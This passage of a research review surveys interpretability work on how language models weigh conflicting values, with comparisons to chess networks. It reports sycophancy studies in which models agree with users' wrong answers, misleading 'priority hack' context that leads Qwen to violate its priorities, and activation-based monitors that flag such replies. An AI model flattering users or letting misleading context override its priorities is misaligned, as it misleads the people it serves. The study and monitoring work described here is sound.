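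Che and Wu later added six pairs in which both values are protective, and the axis is weak for these pairs. The cosine similarity between a withheld pair's own direction and the axis was 0.19 to 0.45 for the first ten pairs, but only 0.01 to 0.18 for the protective ones. The square of the cosine is the share of a direction's squared length that the axis accounts for, which is at most 20% in the first group and 3% in the second. Most of what distinguishes honesty from privacy, for example, must therefore lie in directions other than the axis.

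The axis appears to represent more than refusal, though the two are related because a model that declines a request usually protects someone at the expense of helpfulness. Che and Wu estimated a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B from 434 refusals. It overlapped with the axis (cosine 0.3 to 0.5), but removing it left most of the predictive signal. The composed direction also predicted withheld pairs better than refusal did, by 0.07 to 0.15 in three models, though not reliably in the smallest Qwen. The clearest evidence comes from Mistral, where only five of 15,160 replies counted as refusals, yet the composed directions still predicted the model's choices well above chance.

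These tests would not rule out a broader kind of caution. The model might compute how careful a reply should be, which would affect warnings, hedges and omitted details as well as refusals. That single number would separate helpfulness from every protective value and transfer between pairs, and changing it would steer all of them at once. It would help little in choosing between honesty and privacy, where either choice can be the careful one. Che and Wu found something close to this.

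The axis probably does not represent conflict resolution in general. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of format conflict and tested them on another. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 (chance level) in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b.

One axis may also be too few, because Schwartz's circle needs two dimensions. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors for 20 values reproduce the circle. In a base model (one without chat training), the similarities between the best set of vectors had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the similarities the circle predicts. In the chat version, the correlation fell to 0.33. Some vectors trained directly to change the model's output steered about as well, but their similarities had almost no relation to the circle. Success at steering is therefore weak evidence that a set of vectors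 reflects how a model organises its values.

### When a composed direction points the wrong way

A value's loading is only as reliable as the pairs that connect it to the other values. Among the first ten pairs, privacy appears only against autonomy. In the earlier example, autonomy has a loading of −0.15, so a gap of 0.40 would give privacy 0.25, just below honesty's 0.30. If sampling error raised the gap to 0.50, privacy would get 0.35, and the composed direction for honesty against privacy would reverse.

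Before collecting the six protective pairs, Che and Wu used the first ten to predict which value each new direction would favour. They correctly predicted non-manipulation over wellbeing in the two larger Qwen models, but predicted the wrong order for honesty against privacy and fairness against privacy. When they resampled the requests, the honesty–privacy direction was reversed in 88% of resamples for Qwen2.5-14B and 85% for Mistral. Much of the problem in Mistral came from the honesty–wellbeing pair, whose direction depended on 9 to 27 replies that departed from the usual outcome.

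Fitting all sixteen pairs together improved the results, but not for every pair. For fairness against privacy, the predicted sign agreed with the pair's own data in 89% of resamples in Qwen2.5-14B, but in only 39% to 67% in the other four models. Anyone using composed directions to monitor a model would need at least a few labelled replies from each new pair to check the sign.

### Whether the model makes the same trade-off

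The results so far don't show that the model assigns potentials to values and compares them, because the method assumes additivity. If harmlessness is 0.40 above helpfulness and helpfulness is 0.15 above autonomy, harmlessness must be 0.55 above autonomy. Withheld pairs test this assumption only loosely, because a prediction succeeds whenever the sign is right. Some of the sixteen pairs form triangles, such as honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, so a stricter test would check whether two of the measured gaps in each triangle sum to the third.

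With a single axis, the formula is even more restrictive. All margins for a given reply are multiples of the same reading, so before calibration only two rankings of the ten values are possible, one the reverse of the other. A model that puts honesty above helpfulness and helpfulness above privacy in the same context fits neither ranking unless privacy has a lower loading than helpfulness. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws an arrow from one value to another whenever the model favours the first in a given context. The resulting graph can contain cycles, such as honesty over privacy, privacy over fairness and fairness over honesty, which no set of loadings can express.

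The most informative test of whether a model weighs two separate considerations would be to raise honesty's potential, leave helpfulness's alone and see whether the reply changes. The formula also rules out this test, because both potentials are multiples of **u**ᵀ**h** and changing one always changes the other. Like the preference vector in Gemma, the axis can't show whether the network adds two considerations together or merged them earlier. The neurons that helpfulness and harmlessness share in reward models are ambiguous in a similar way.

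The judge, a language model, supplies the labels for fitting the directions and also scores the steered replies. If it counts a disclaimer as protection, Che and Wu will find a direction for disclaimers, and steering along it will look like a change in values. The requests are also synthetic, and people who disguise a harmful request, or who don't realise they are asking for private information, may write quite differently. Human ratings of a sample of steered replies and a test on real conversations would address both problems.

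Finally, the method requires researchers to specify which two values are in conflict. A six-value version of the study suggests that the margin between two named values misses relevant information in the activations. At the end of the prompt, all six potentials together predicted violations of the stated priority with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with about 0.72 for a single margin.

In that version, Che and Wu also tested *priority hacks*, a term from Tang and colleagues for misleading context that changes which value a model puts first. When they added such context to conflicts that Qwen2.5-7B had handled safely, the model committed a violation in 11% to 17% of cases. The margin identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for a classifier on the prompt's text. The margin had an advantage because it used activations from the start of the reply, but a monitor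 could use the margin to stop a reply early.

### Probes for single values

Most work on values inside language models studies them one at a time. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models. GPT-4o rated how strongly each word of a text related to a value, from 0 to 6, and the probes learned to predict these ratings from the models' activations. Although trained on abstract explanations of each value, the probes also worked on stories that illustrate it and on reasoning about decisions. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on the matching probe than on the others.

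This is good evidence that a model represents equality in a similar way in definitions and in stories, but it does not show how much weight the model gives equality. A reply might explain that honesty matters but that a friend's feelings matter more here. An honesty probe should score that reply highly, even though it puts kindness first. Subtracting the honesty score from a kindness score wouldn't help, because the two scales come from separate ratings of words and have no common unit. Che and Wu's margin avoids this problem because it is learned from the outcome of the conflict.

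When a model had to choose between two actions, using these probes to strengthen a value made it more likely to take the action that expressed that value. The test left out cases where the model already had a firm preference, so it shows influence only over close choices. To estimate an exchange rate between two opposed values, researchers could steer towards both at once and look for the strengths at which the model is equally likely to choose either action. But this would compare the strengths of two added vectors, which may not match the weight an unmodified model gives each value.

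Two single-value probes can at least help to detect a conflict. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trains one probe for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and another for utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. It combines their probabilities into a conflict score,

$$C=|p_d-p_u|\times\min(c_d,c_u),\qquad c=2\,|p-0.5|.$$

If the probes return 0.9 and 0.1, each has a confidence of 0.8 and C is 0.64. If both return 0.9, or if one returns 0.5, C is 0. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged, so C measures how strongly the frameworks disagree but doesn't predict which one will prevail. A priority margin predicts a winner for any pair of values, whether or not they conflict. A monitor could use conflict scores to find a conflicting pair and a priority margin to predict which value will prevail, provided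 the probes for each value are accurate on the same prompts.

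## Whether findings from games carry over to language models

Findings could carry over from games to language models in three senses. The same methods may work on both kinds of model, both kinds may contain the same internal structures, or a conclusion about one kind may predict what researchers will find in the other. One of these can be true without the others, since a linear probe can work on both kinds of model and still find different things in each.

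The clearest evidence would come from running the same protocol on game-playing networks and language models. Sandmann and colleagues list this comparison as future work, and their discussion of language models relies on separate studies with different tasks and measures. They acknowledge that Leela's late override could come from chess, from the network's design, or from something more general. No Leela network has the design that most language models use, so studying Leela alone can't show which explanation is right.

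### Methods without an answer key

Probes, patching and steering work on both game networks and language models because they need only a network's activations and something to predict or change. The layer-by-layer maps of AlphaZero's training also have a counterpart in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning on a board game represent threats, strategic situations and the winner. It covers all layers at several stages of training.

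What researchers lose when they move from chess to value conflicts is the means of checking their results:

| What a researcher needs | Chess network | Chat model facing a value conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A label for each consideration | A score computed from the board | A rating by a person or another model |
| The best choice | A puzzle's solution or a deep search | Often disputed |
| The training target for a new case | Run the search again | At best a reward model's score |
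| A list of the options | The legal moves | Too many replies to list |
| An overall evaluation | The value head's output | An estimate from repeated choices |

McGrath and colleagues had a Stockfish score for every position, but in the main dataset that Che and Wu used for priority margins, 19% of replies had judge scores too close to zero to count as decisions. Lin and colleagues could test a feature's description against the rules of chess, but no program can check whether the description "ethical considerations" fits a feature.

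The missing training target matters most for explaining errors. Rerunning Leela's search showed that the fault lay in the network rather than in its training target. If a chat model refuses a harmless request, its developer can score the refusal with the reward model, but a high score might only mean that the reward model has the same fault.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest adapting their concept preference measure to track tendencies such as truthfulness through a language model's layers. In chess, the measure averages a score over every legal move. A language model has too many possible replies for this, since a 20-word reply with ten plausible choices for each word has 10²⁰ versions. Researchers would have to sample replies or limit the model to a few fixed answers.

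Games can still help by showing which methods work when the answer is known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on a chess model and as many on an Othello model. They scored each autoencoder on how well its features recovered known facts about the board. Such tests can expose a poor training method before anyone uses it on text, although the best method for chess may not be the best for text.

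### Late override in language models

Leela's late override is a good test case for shared structure, because researchers have applied the logit lens to similar conflicts in language models. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 language models classification tasks with mislabelled examples. In a review task, for example, positive reviews in the prompt were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". After 40 such examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 37.4% of new texts correctly on average over 14 datasets, compared with 65.5% after correctly labelled examples.

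Switching off the late layers, which is equivalent to reading the answer from an earlier layer, recovered some of the lost accuracy. The table gives accuracy after misleading examples for three of the models.

| Model | Whole network | Late layers off | Only late attention off | Only late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
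| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-J's accuracy falls 10.3 points between the earlier layer and the output, so at least 10.3% of its answers must have changed from right to wrong. The drop is much smaller in the other two models, and in GPT-NeoX it is less than the standard error of about 1.5 points. However, Halawi and colleagues report that an earlier layer was more accurate than the output in all 11 models, and on every dataset in Llama 2 7B.

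In GPT-J, much of the harm from misleading examples comes from late attention heads that find similar examples in the prompt and copy their labels. Setting five of these heads to zero closed 38.9% of the performance gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with misleading ones, with little loss in performance when the examples were correct. The researchers chose the heads using a separate toy task, so the result doesn't depend on picking the heads that worked best on the test data.

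This resembles what happens in Leela, where an earlier layer also does better than the output and a targeted intervention restores some of the correct answers. But in Leela, the final MLP does most of the overriding, since the correct move still ranks first after the final attention step in 63.4% of overridden puzzles. The late MLPs in GPT-J have little effect. The timing also differs, because GPT-J's accuracy after correct examples diverges from its accuracy after misleading ones between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the network.

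GPT-J's answers also may not be wrong, since forty consistent examples could mean that the user wants the labels swapped. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset, the earlier layers no longer beat chance. Those layers therefore seem to rely on the usual meanings of the label words, and later layers seem to add information from the examples. Leela's error is clearer, because each puzzle has one move that is much better than the rest.

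In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied *sycophancy*, in this case agreeing with a user who is wrong. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models picked the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. By comparison, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly would pick any given wrong option about 13% of the time. How often a model agreed with the user differed by at most 4.4 points between users who claimed to be beginners and those who claimed to be experts.

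To follow the choice through the layers, Wang and colleagues read a raw score l for each of the four options with the logit lens and rescaled it:

$$DS(x)=\frac{l_x-\min(l)}{\max(l)-\min(l)}.$$

The leading option scores 1 and the last scores 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct option pulls ahead in layers 16 to 19 when the user gives no opinion. When the user names a wrong option, that option pulls ahead instead, and the correct one doesn't gain a strong lead at any layer.

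Sandmann and colleagues cite this as a case where late layers override a correct answer, but the results don't fit that description well. The user's opinion seems to stop the correct answer from forming, whereas in Leela the correct move ranks first and then loses its place. Averages could hide some questions where the correct option briefly led. Researchers could count these questions and compare the total with the number expected from random variation between layers.

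Wang and colleagues also patched activations between prompts with and without the opinion. Patching in activations from the neutral prompt reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised sycophancy on neutral prompts to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the last in this model, where replacing the activations comes close to replacing the answer. The result confirms that late activations determine the answer, but it doesn't show where the user's opinion took effect.

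### Language models trained on chess games

Language models trained only on chess moves are an intermediate case, because they learn by predicting text but researchers can still compare what they represent with the actual board. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models on 16 million human games written as lists of moves. The models were trained only to predict the next character and were never given a board or the rules. Linear probes on the larger, 16-layer model identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained copy.

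The model also represents how strong the players are, since strong and weak players make different moves. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen then changed both representations. Erasing a piece from the activations, while leaving the list of moves unchanged, should make the model play as if the piece were gone. This edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. To change the skill estimate, Karvonen added the difference between average activations in games by strong and weak players. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to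 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves lead the model to predict weak play. If so, this is another way a model can perform below its ability, and it doesn't require the model to have found and rejected a better move.

These experiments don't show how the model weighs material against position. Karvonen's probes covered the squares and the players' ratings. Karvonen and colleagues looked for yes/no properties such as pins but didn't measure how much weight each one gets. The review of earlier work in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) mentions piece locations and player strength. Lomasov and colleagues, whose chess transformer reads each position as a line of text, probed six positional themes but not material.

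A probe for material would almost certainly succeed in Karvonen's model, because adding up the piece values on the 64 decoded squares already gives the material balance. Measuring the weight the model puts on material is harder, since the model has no value head. Researchers could instead estimate how the probability the model assigns to a move depends on the material it wins and the king safety it gives up. They could then add the skill vector and see whether the trade-off between material and king safety changes.

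There is also some doubt about whether such models use the board that a probe finds. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess games and had an opponent play legal moves meant to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded at least sometimes against every model, and nearly always against most. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

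If this model relied on the board that the probe decodes, misleading the probe should also cause illegal moves. But an opponent that chose moves to maximise the probe's error caused an illegal move in only about 6% of games, less often than an opponent playing at random. When the model did make an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the decoded board, which suggests that the probe often decoded the position correctly even when the model broke the rules.

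Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, so their result may not contradict Karvonen's edits. By that layer, a model may have finished using the board to choose its move, even if probes can still decode the board. Karvonen's board probes were most accurate before the last layer. The edits are therefore good evidence that the board affects the choice at some point, but the illegal moves show that the model doesn't apply the rules reliably.

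Success on puzzles doesn't prove understanding either. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that a 25-million-parameter model trained only for chess puzzles did better on beginner puzzles than recent open-source language models trained on chess. The paper attributes such results to pattern matching rather than a deeper grasp of the game.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) feeds the activations of a Leela chess network into a language model that writes chess commentary. The activations improved the commentary, and replacing them with a general encoding of the board kept only a fraction of the improvement. The language model can therefore use what the chess network has computed, but this doesn't show that it would represent the same considerations without those activations.

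### Differences that could block transfer

A chess network has one final goal, so it can merge material and king safety into an expected result, while a language model may need to keep honesty and privacy separate. But training towards a single reward can impose a common scale, and Gilg and colleagues found one direction that largely tracks the net result when two preferences conflict. Che and Wu's predictions barely improved when they allowed two shared dimensions instead of one. However, they tested this on only five pairs of values, from a set in which nearly every pair involves helpfulness or autonomy, so the result is weak evidence about honesty against privacy. Helpfulness and harmlessness share neurons in reward models, but this could happen whether the models merge the two or keep them separate. The difference in goals is therefore a reason to expect less merging in language models,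 but it doesn't show that they merge less.

Chess also has fixed rules. The definition of an attacked piece is the same in every position, while whether a reply is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. Chess networks often fail to learn exact concepts, even though fixed rules might lead us to expect more exact concepts from them than from language models. All 24 of Balogh and Jelasity's models could be led into illegal moves, and the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied drops from grandmaster strength to near amateur level when the pieces start on different squares. Fixed rules do make such failures easier to detect.

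Personas are a more serious obstacle. Leela has one style of play, while a chat model's preferences can reverse when a prompt gives it another character, so a weight measured in the default assistant may not hold elsewhere. The nearest equivalent in chess is Maia-3's rating setting. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, the network represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors:

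$$\mathbf{e}_k=\gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

The chess model represents a rating of 700 as 86% "weak" and 14% "strong", and a rating of 2500 as an even mixture. Changing this one input changes how much each layer contributes to a move. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that in the earlier model of that name, some concepts become easier to decode at higher ratings while others don't change. Chess can therefore show how a change of character affects a network whose parameters stay fixed. But it covers only the easier part of the problem, because weak and strong players both want to win, while a language model's characters can have different goals, as an evil persona and a helpful assistant do.

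The evidence so far suggests that late overrides are not generally a result of post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a chat model that has already learned to predict text. Halawi and colleagues found the effect in eight models without instruction training and in instruction-trained versions of three of them. Some of the seven models Wang and colleagues studied, such as Pythia, also had no post-training, and they too agreed with the user's wrong answers. Neither study rules out that post-training changes the size of an override or creates new ones by adding new habits on top of older knowledge.

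Some post-training resembles Leela's training. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's search with a method in which a language model samples several chains of reasoning and training reinforces those that reach a correct answer. Leela's search can overcome a bad first guess by looking at what happens next, but sampling depends entirely on what the model already tends to write. If one chain in 1,000 is correct and training samples 16 per problem, the chance of finding at least one correct chain is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. Otherwise, there is no correct chain to reinforce. A bias like Leela's could therefore be harder to correct in a language model trained this way.

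### Predicting one kind of model from the other

The Leela results are a useful source of hypotheses about language models, but so far a poor guide to their mechanisms. Someone who knew only those results might have correctly guessed that a language model's earlier layers sometimes give better answers than its final output. But they would probably have looked for the cause in the final MLP, which is the wrong place in GPT-J. They would probably also have expected to find a correct answer that sycophancy later suppressed, which Wang and colleagues didn't find.

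Findings from one language model don't reliably carry over to another either. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B represents agreement with false facts and agreement with opinions in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B does. Similarly, steering with the preference vector worked in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen-3.5-122B. A mismatch between Leela and one language model might therefore be ordinary variation between networks. To attribute it to the difference between games and text, researchers would need to compare several models of each kind and find larger differences between the two groups than within them.

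Such a comparison could start with choices between two fixed answers. The chess networks would choose between a sound sacrifice and a safe move, and the language models would choose between an honest reply and a flattering one, with each reply labelled by a single letter. For both, researchers would measure how often one option leads in an intermediate layer but loses in the output, and compare that rate with the rate for equally difficult choices without a conflict. They would then switch off the late attention and the late MLPs separately to see which restores the earlier choice.
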